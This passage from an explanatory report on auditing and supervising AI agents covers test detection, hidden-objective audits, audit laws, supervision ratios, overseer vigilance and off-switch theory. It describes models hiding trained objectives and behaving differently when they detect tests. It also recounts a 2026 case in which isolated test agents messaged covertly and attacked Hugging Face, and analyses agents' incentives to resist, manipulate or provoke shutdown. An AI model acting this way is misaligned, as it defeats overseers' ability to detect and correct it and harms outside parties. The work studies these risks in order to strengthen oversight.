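Every bound so far relies on the agent behaving the same way in the cases people check as in the cases they don't. An action audit can nearly guarantee this if the auditor draws her sample at random the next morning from records the agent cannot alter, because the agent could not have known when it acted which actions she would check.

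System audits lack this protection, because testers have to stage a situation and the model may notice. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. AISI had the same worry about the simulations it used to test GPT-6 Astra.

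Suppose a model detects a test with probability *a*, and never misbehaves when it does. Its failure rate in tests is (1 − *a*) times its rate in real use, so *n* tests without a failure bound the real rate at 3/(*n*(1 − *a*)). If the model detects nine tests in ten, testers need ten times as many clean results for the same assurance. If it detects every test, no number of clean results is enough. Testers do not know *a* for the behaviour that worries them most, because to measure it they would have to catch the model misbehaving when it did not detect a test.

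A model might detect a test without behaving differently because of it, but the bound is valid only if somebody has grounds for believing this.

### Finding a hidden objective

Some researchers have tried to measure how well audits work by giving auditors a model with a secret that the researchers already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It developed the objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, and added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong. It also exploited flaws that it had encountered only in the documents.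 The researchers trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and they found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. Later in 2025 Anthropic gave an AI agent the same problem. The agent succeeded in 13 percent of its investigations, and in 42 percent when it pooled findings from many investigations.

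Auditing a single model with one secret can't show how well audits work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one hidden behaviour. The 14 behaviours include flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four versions of every behaviour.

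The auditor in these tests was an AI agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as a success if any of the ten was right, and repeated each audit sixteen times. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool tested raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second AI model to write many different openings of raw text. The audited model continued these outside the usual chat format, where it might reveal things it had learned to hide as an assistant.

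The agent's success depended more on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour than on which tool it used. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits of models trained on documents. It gained much less on models trained on demonstrations, and almost nothing on those that had also received the stronger training against confessing. This is a problem for real audits, where auditors can't count on getting the easier kind of model.

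The two experiments seem to conflict on how much access auditors need. In 2025 the only team to fail was the one without access to the model's weights or training data. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered the model's internal workings did worse than the best tools that only sent it text, and one of them, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3 percent. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's three successful teams could search the training data, which none of the AuditBench tools allowed. Haiku's poor use of the tools may also have contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up good evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes ignored the tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn it into a guess. The 2025 failure is also weak evidence because it involved only one team. Neither experiment suggests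 that ordinary customer access is enough, since even the best text-only tools require a way of querying the model that a vendor may not offer to the public.

Both experiments were easier than a real audit in one respect, because every model had something to find. A real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find, and a list of ten guesses would not settle that, even if one of them were right. However, Haiku was not a leading model even when the study came out, so a stronger auditor would probably do better today.

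These success rates help estimate how much reassurance a clean system audit provides. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. A clean audit lowers the chance that the model has such a behaviour from 10 percent to 6.7 percent if the audit's success rate is 35.5 percent, and to 4.5 percent if it is 58 percent. Repeating the same audit helps less than one would hope, because each method is better at finding some behaviours than others. With chat access alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 and the habit of deferring in 41. A retailer's consultant who wanted a second opinion would do better to use a different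 method than to repeat the first.

### Making developers submit to audits

Auditors can't get a model's training data unless the developer cooperates, and until recently no American law required developers to allow audits. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York already required such companies to publish information about how they manage catastrophic risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the new element, since earlier laws relied on developers' own accounts.

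The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer, from January 2028, to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

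The audit mainly examines the company, and the law does not require the auditor to sample a model's actions or search it for hidden objectives. The auditor judges the developer against a framework that the developer writes itself. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight, but it mostly lets the developer decide how demanding the framework is. A company could therefore pass by making modest promises and keeping them, though the auditor would still catch a company that promised a lot and did little.

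In addition to this annual check, the Act relies on reports of problems as they arise. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, members of the public can report them too, and employees who disclose violations have legal protection. The reportable incident a developer is least likely to notice is a model deceiving it in order to subvert the developer's controls. Such deception is reportable if it materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

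The penalties look weak by Becker's test. A first violation costs up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. Even the larger fine is at most 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. A developer that would gain $10 million by skipping a required safeguard would still profit if the state were certain to catch it once. An embarrassing published report may deter more than the fine, if enough of it is left unredacted.

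Auditors need oversight too, and California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, and people will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company within twelve months of auditing it. The final version only forbids them to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired afterwards still has a reason to be lenient. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, SB 813, at the same time. According to CIO Dive, it sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

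Federal arrangements are voluntary. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the signatories asked President Trump to release the framework the government uses to review frontier models. Without access to the criteria, outsiders cannot judge what it means for a model to have gone through the review.

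On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on advanced AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that stopped cooperating after a bad audit would break a public promise but not the law.

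In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could see training data and internal use of models that an annual visitor might miss. They would also rely on the company for access and work beside the people they are judging, so their usefulness depends heavily on whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

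### The October 2026 watchdog report

An organisation may fail to follow its own rules for checking AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found this at the Pentagon. In 2021 the Pentagon issued six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage monitoring AI systems after deployment. The GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets, and published the results on 14 October 2026. KJZZ reports that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects once in use. Officials on four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

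An answer of "don't know" doesn't rule out monitoring, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The sample is also tiny, and the GAO did not draw it at random from the more than 300 projects. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But deciding whether to monitor a weapon is part of designing it, because engineers have to build in the records that a monitor or auditor will need. An official who doesn't know during development whether a system will be monitored may be building one that nobody can audit properly later.

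The tenets come from a memo and are not binding like a formal Pentagon instruction, according to Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. Most of the people who were supposed to promote them were not in place. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan remained incomplete in April 2026, and that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* also describes.

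The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. In February only three of the responsible AI division's ten posts were filled, and officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

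## Noticing trouble in time to intervene

The retailer's manager can learn from an audit what the agent did wrong yesterday. But to prevent harm by stopping the agent, he has to notice trouble early enough for an order to change the outcome.

### When a veto comes soon enough

The intervention delay has four parts. Someone must detect the problem and decide to stop the system, the order must reach it, and the system must halt. A veto prevents a harm only if

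*detect + decide + transmit + halt < time to irreversible harm*

where the time to harm runs from the moment the harmful course of action begins.

Suppose that at noon the agent starts putting wrong addresses on parcels, which the courier will collect at four. A clerk checks the agent's feed once an hour, so she notices within 60 minutes if she recognises the problem at her first look. The manager takes 15 minutes to decide to stop the agent, the order takes one minute to reach the software, and the agent spends four minutes finishing work it has already queued. The agent therefore stops within 80 minutes, while the parcels are still in the warehouse. If the clerk checked only at five o'clock, the parcels would already be gone, even if the agent could be stopped instantly.

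For an email, the time to harm is close to zero, because nobody can recall a message that a customer has read. The manager can lengthen the time to harm instead of shortening the delay. If the company's mail server holds each of the agent's messages for twenty minutes, a stop order issued in that time will still work, and customers will hardly notice the wait.

Other harms build up gradually and have no single deadline. For these, overseers have to decide how much damage they can accept before a stop takes effect, and design for a delay short enough to keep the damage within that limit.

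### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault on the morning of 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

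A technician installing new code had missed one of the eight servers in Knight's order router, the system that sends orders to the exchanges. That server still held an old function that no longer detected when an order was complete, so when customers' orders reached it that morning, it kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of those minutes.

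Knight could have detected the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that named the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff noticed a large position building in one account. Their monitoring tool sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. It also did not display the account limits, so staff had to remember them.

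That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about one second.

Knight's technology team spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong while the router kept trading, because the firm had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted fix, it removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

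Knight could have stopped the router without knowing the cause of the problem. The SEC faulted the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would have shown several million orders leaving and only 212 entering. At the average rate, software that cut off the router when the unexplained positions reached $100 million would have acted after about 40 seconds. Knight would then have lost about $7 million, if losses were proportional to the positions. The firm already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group.

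A retailer can copy this for its agent by having software compare the number of refunds with the number of complaints and suspend the agent when the two diverge. But this catches only faults that change those numbers. If the agent refunds the wrong customers at a normal rate, somebody has to read the complaints to find out. Detection may therefore take up most of the delay with an AI agent, whereas Knight's senior staff noticed the trouble soon after the market opened.

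### How many agents one person can watch

Somebody who watches several machines looks at each of them less often. Roboticists have a formula for how far she can stretch, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call fan-out:

*number of machines = time each runs unattended ÷ attention time + 1*

If an agent can run for five minutes unattended and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can supervise 11 agents (300 ÷ 30 + 1). While the first agent runs, she can attend to the other ten and return to it just as it needs her.

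Anthropic has reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once. If each supervisor watched 11 agents, the company would need about 2,700 supervisors on duty. If the agents ran day and night and the supervisors worked forty-hour weeks, it would have to employ about 11,500.

It could manage with 100 overseers on duty if each supervised 300 agents, but at 30 seconds per visit, each agent would run for two and a half hours between visits. An agent working at the pace of the retailer's would take nearly 1,300 actions in that time. The formula allows any ratio of agents to overseers if the overseers accept a long enough wait before detecting a problem.

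The formula's unattended time also measures usefulness, not safety. Olsen and Goodrich define it as how long a robot can go without attention before its progress falls below an acceptable level. The simple robot in their example stops at an obstacle and waits, which wastes time but hurts nobody, but an agent that has misread its instructions may keep working at full speed. For safety, the unattended time must be short enough that a supervisor who finds trouble on her next visit can still prevent the harm.

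Zhu and Cai warn that an agent's benchmark time horizon is not how long it can safely remain unattended. Researchers often use this measure to describe an agent's ability. It is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. The test tasks are comparatively clean, a 50 percent success rate is too low for many uses, and human working time is a proxy for difficulty. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might fail within ten minutes at a task that takes a person eight hours.

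Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with people who guided up to 18 simulated robots through mazes. With robots that stopped at every obstacle, each person kept an average of 1.5 active at once. With robots that planned a route around nearby obstacles, the average rose to 5.1, and to 9.1 when the mazes had fewer obstacles. Making one type of robot five times as fast cut the average from 4.4 to 1.6, because each robot ran into its next difficulty sooner. Speed is one of the main reasons companies buy agents, and the same effect would make fast agents harder to supervise in large numbers.

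The researchers' advance estimates of unattended time, made by letting robots run alone, were consistently too high. In practice, players stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or set robots shorter goals because they did not trust them. Attention time also seems to grow with the number of machines. The supervisor has to work out which machine needs her, recall what it was doing, solve its problem and give the command, and the first two steps take longer with more machines.

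(Some of the first participants simply sat out the time and collected their pay. Olsen and Wood switched to races with cash prizes, so their figures describe people who were trying hard.)

Machines also wait while the supervisor is busy elsewhere or has lost track of what is happening. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added these waits to a simulation of uncrewed aircraft. The number that one operator could handle fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. It fell by 36 percent even when the aircraft mostly ran themselves and the operator dealt only with exceptions, which is how many companies would like to supervise agents. Applying the same reductions to the example gives a rough idea of what they could mean for 30,000 agents:

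| Assumption | Agents per supervisor | Supervisors on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 11 | 2,700 |
| 36 percent reduction | 7 | 4,300 |
| 67 percent reduction | 3.6 | 8,300 |

### One commander and a hundred robots

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has sponsored trials in which one person directed far more machines than this. Teams in its OFFSET programme sent swarms of ground robots and drones on missions at the US Army's urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the workload of one team's commanders in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They used an algorithm that estimates overall workload from several components and compares it with a threshold for overload.

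In one particularly hard multi-day exercise, the commanders were overloaded only 3 percent of the time, according to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Adams said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the workload estimate crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander completed the missions, often in challenging temperatures and wind. According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, she expects the result to matter for delivery drones, which make business sense only if one person can be responsible for many of them.

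This is consistent with the formula. If a commander gave 100 robots 30 seconds each, one at a time, every robot would have to run alone for about 50 minutes between turns. The commanders instead gave orders to groups, choosing a tactic and letting the software assign the vehicles. Someone who directs 100 robots in ten groups only has to make decisions for ten groups.

The trials are good evidence that a person can direct a large swarm through a mission, but much weaker evidence that she would notice one robot doing something harmful, because she could miss it and still have a low workload and complete the mission. A commander who hasn't seen that a drone is off course feels no extra strain. The 3 percent is also an average, equal to about 14 minutes in an eight-hour day. A veto matters most during those minutes if overload tends to come when several things go wrong together.

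Retailers could group their agents in the same way and supervise refunds and deliveries, for example, as two streams. A manager would quickly see a general rise in refunds, but would be less likely to see one agent sending a customer's details to a stranger.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

All these ratios depend on the supervisor noticing trouble when she looks. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped a double step. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second, he reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

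People are more likely to miss rare things, even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. The harmful actions in the retailer's example are rarer still, at four in 2,000. Unlike the people searching for tools, the clerk reads text and can look things up, so neither experiment gives her actual miss rate.

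Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, connected this weakness to the design of automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that they could not automate, including taking over in an emergency. But operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose the skill. The first generation may manage with skills they learned before automation, but their successors never learn them. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

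Bainbridge's argument about checking decisions is even closer to the case of AI agents. If a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the operator cannot check in real time whether each decision is correct. At best he can judge whether the results look acceptable. Higher-level oversight starts from this conclusion and gives the retailer's manager the same task. The problem of skill remains, because he still needs to know what an acceptable result looks like.

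Medicine provides some recent evidence that the skill does fade. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28 percent of cases before the centres introduced it and 22 percent afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, and other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

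### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to agents spend less time looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, so they get less practice in the skills they need to judge that work. Novices may never acquire those skills. Experienced developers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code that passes its tests is correct.

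They also worry about a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less careful, even if no developer intends this. The overseer's approval is then a faulty measure, like the retailer's count of closed complaints.

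The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from other activities. Mitchell and colleagues cite, for example, early findings that people who write essays with a language model show reduced connectivity between brain regions. Those findings do not show that a clerk who supervises agents for a year gets worse at spotting a bad refund. Nobody seems to have followed overseers of agents long enough to find out.

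They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine judges a document already in front of her, whereas an agent's user has to keep track of a plan as it is carried out. This explains why adapting could be harder, but it doesn't establish that people will fail to adapt. In response to those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, they argue that these help only a person who still has the attention and skill to use them.

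They collect remedies from earlier research and add a few new proposals. They test none of these, and the support for them varies a good deal.

One proposal is to rotate people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and it has some of the best direct evidence. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tried something similar in a flight simulator in 1996, with people who were monitoring an automated engine display while doing other work. During the first 40 minutes, they missed most automation failures. Some participants then controlled the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures after they returned to monitoring. The retailer could have its clerk settle complaints herself for part of every shift, which would also help preserve her knowledge of the work.

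Experimental evidence supports making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of forcing people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they simply received explanations. They also liked the most effective designs least, so a vendor that competes on customer satisfaction has a reason to leave them out.

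Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's August trial, and suggest that missing one should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Airports similarly test their screeners by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images.

Other signs of fading attention are easier to collect but also easier to misread. A company could track whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. A reviewer who knows her employer times her reviews can also leave each one open longer without reading it.

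They also want employers to separate roles, so that the overseer doesn't gain from the output she approves, and to drop productivity targets that punish careful checking. Unlike advice to concentrate harder, breaks, rotation, planted errors and separate roles still work when the overseer's judgement has already slipped. But none of them makes her much faster. Even a rested, highly skilled supervisor would have taken more than a second to notice that Knight's account had passed its limit.

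### Two intrusions in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, whose systems were not part of the test.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring software worked.

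OpenAI took about nine days to intervene, but the attack was over after three. Throughout that time, OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to those agents, but had no authority over them and could only defend its own systems. A fast shutdown switch would not have affected the attack, because nearly all of the delay was time taken to detect the problem.

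Isolated agents should exchange no messages at all, so the first message was already a reason to stop the test. OpenAI could therefore have detected the problem faster without anyone reading the messages, 70,000 of which would have taken one person about 194 hours at ten seconds each. To act on the first message, it would have needed a record of traffic between agents that the agents could not alter, a preset rule that any such traffic suspends the evaluation, and either an automatic stop or a person with the authority to order one, on duty even at weekends, since the attack began on a Saturday.

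Supervisors checking each agent separately might well have missed this. At 11 agents per supervisor, the evaluation would have needed about 110 people, and each might have seen a few odd messages without realising that hundreds of other agents were involved. A person or a program had to look at all the agents together.

The decisive signal is easy to pick out afterwards, but an overseer who tries to catch every suspicious event will get more alarms than they can check. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agent sessions a day and three go seriously wrong. A detector that catches all three but also flags 1 percent of the harmless sessions raises about 300 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Staff would probably soon treat them as Knight's staff treated the 97 emails. A rule against something that should never happen, such as contact between isolated agents, produces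 far fewer false alarms. The company can also tolerate more false alarms in an evaluation than in a live service, because pausing a test doesn't inconvenience customers.

An intrusion at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to discover. The access occurred on 18 June 2026, and nobody discovered it until August, at least 44 days later. The Australian government heard about it only on 10 September, at least ten days after the discovery and 84 days after the intrusion.

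Better monitoring could have shortened only the first of these gaps. The second began after somebody knew, and shortening it requires a duty to report quickly, like the 72-hour limit in the Illinois law. The delay matters because the people who can close the access, check what was taken or warn patients often aren't the ones who detect the intrusion, and they can't act until someone tells them. If a daily check of connections against a list of permitted ones had caught the access, and a report had followed within 72 hours, the government would have known by 22 June.

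## Keeping the power to shut a system down

After someone notices the trouble, stopping the system requires three more things. There must be a technical means that works, such as software that cuts the agent off from the payment system. Someone available must have the authority to use it. That person must also be willing to accept the consequences, which for the retailer might be an afternoon of unanswered complaints.

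An overseer may lack the means, the right or the willingness to shut a system down. The Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 had the right to hold fire, but the launcher settings left it no means of doing so. Hugging Face would have been willing to stop OpenAI's agents in July but had no right to. Willingness is the hardest to check beforehand, because a company learns whether it is willing to stop a system only when stopping is expensive.

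Shutdown mechanisms also become harder to secure as systems improve. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, note that a simple program is easy to stop with a button, but an agent is harder to stop once it can consider disabling its shutdown code, talking its programmers out of pressing the button, or building other agents that have no button. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to do these things, because it will usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running.

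### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what people want may have a reason to leave the button alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed an agent whose only aim is to benefit its overseer. It is considering an action, and it does not know exactly what the action is worth to her. Call that value *U*. The agent has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass her, which is worth E[*U*], the average value of *U* given what the agent believes.
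- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. If she permits the action when *U* is positive and vetoes it when *U* is negative, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average, while waiting for the human to decide is worth 9 because she vetoes the bad case. The difference of 2 is the expected harm her veto avoids, and it is the agent's only reason for keeping the switch.

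Real overseers make mistakes. Let her err with probability *e*, in either direction, so that she permits some bad actions and vetoes some good ones. Waiting then avoids only a share 1 − *e* of the expected harm, and it loses a share *e* of the expected benefit. It beats acting only if

*(1 − e) × expected harm avoided > e × expected benefit lost*

In the example this means 2(1 − *e*) > 9*e*, so *e* must be below 2/11, or about 18 percent. The limit falls quickly as the agent becomes surer that the action is good:

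| Chance that the action is bad | Expected harm avoided | Expected benefit lost | Limit on *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An agent that is more certain needs an overseer who makes almost no mistakes. This is a problem because a more capable agent will often be more certain, and its overseer will often be worse at judging what it does.

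The condition can also be read as a test of whether a veto would change the agent's decision. If the chance of the bad case is 1 percent and the overseer errs 5 percent of the time, a veto raises the agent's estimate of that chance to about 16 percent. The expected value of going ahead would still be about +5, so the agent would treat the veto as probably a mistake.

An agent that takes rare disasters seriously can defer to a mediocre overseer, because it should tolerate more errors when the possible harm is larger. If the one-in-a-thousand case causes a harm of 2,000 instead of 20, the expected harm is 2 again, and the agent should tolerate an overseer who errs 17 percent of the time.

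The kind of mistake an overseer makes also matters. An agent has a reason to bypass an overseer who vetoes good actions, but not one who merely approves bad ones, because waiting for someone who permits everything only delays it. The testers in Anthropic's August trial approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands. In the first example, an overseer who catches 13.6 percent of bad actions prevents only 0.27 of expected harm, so the agent should wait for her only if she vetoes fewer than 3 percent of the good ones.

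Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model error differently, with an overseer who mostly errs when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its incentive to wait is

*σ² × (how strongly her decisions track U) − |μ| × (how often she overrules the agent's best guess)*

An agent has a stronger incentive to let a person switch it off when it is unsure whether its action is good and when the person has good judgement. If it is confident that the action is good, it has less reason to defer to someone erratic. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

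*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the overseer knows what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may then avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose the courier's records tell a retailer's agent that a parcel is lost, while the clerk overseeing it sees only a customer with a suspicious history of claims. The clerk would sensibly veto a refund that the company owes. If the agent can't show her the records, both do better when it pays the refund without asking. From the agent's side, she has a high *e* even though her reasoning is sound. A system far more capable than its overseers would constantly be in this position.

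A designer might respond by making the agent doubt itself more. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that some uncertainty is necessary for an agent to leave its off switch enabled when its overseer is imperfect. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is steeper when it has many actions to choose from. An agent that doubted everything would ask about everything, and the clerk would again have to approve 2,000 actions in an afternoon.

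Soares and colleagues object more fundamentally that uncertainty about goals helps only if the agent resolves it in the right way. They imagine an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging them. Its designers had defined satisfaction wrongly, but the agent was uncertain only about which drug to use, not about the definition.

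Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. In their game, the agent can learn about *U* only from the overseer's decision. If it has other sources, it may do better by disabling the switch, consulting them, and deciding for itself.

### Agents that would accept a stop from anyone

The limit on *e* arises because the agent weighs the overseer's judgement against its own. Other researchers have tried to design agents that accept a stop order without making that comparison.

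Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction. It must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve people's ability to stop it when it changes itself or builds other agents.

The simplest approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the right size for the reward is hard to choose. Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button. The agent can manipulate people to change that chance to 10 percent or 90 percent, but doing so reduces the value of its work by 1.

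| Reward for being shut down | Leave people alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

An agent gains by preventing its shutdown if the reward for being shut down is too small, and by provoking a shutdown, perhaps by doing something alarming, if the reward is too large. It has no reason to interfere only when the reward equals what it expects from continuing to run. Because that expectation changes all the time, a technique called utility indifference keeps adjusting the reward to match it.

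Soares and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to give anything up for manipulation of this kind, but show two ways it still fails. In one, the agent writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It will not do even the slightest extra work to make the machinery obey the shutdown button, however much damage the machinery could do, because the adjusted reward fully compensates it for whatever it would lose in a shutdown.

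In the other failure, an agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected reward is 5. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent counts only the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and with the arm those are all heads, so building it seems to be worth 10. An agent like this would take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever it lost.

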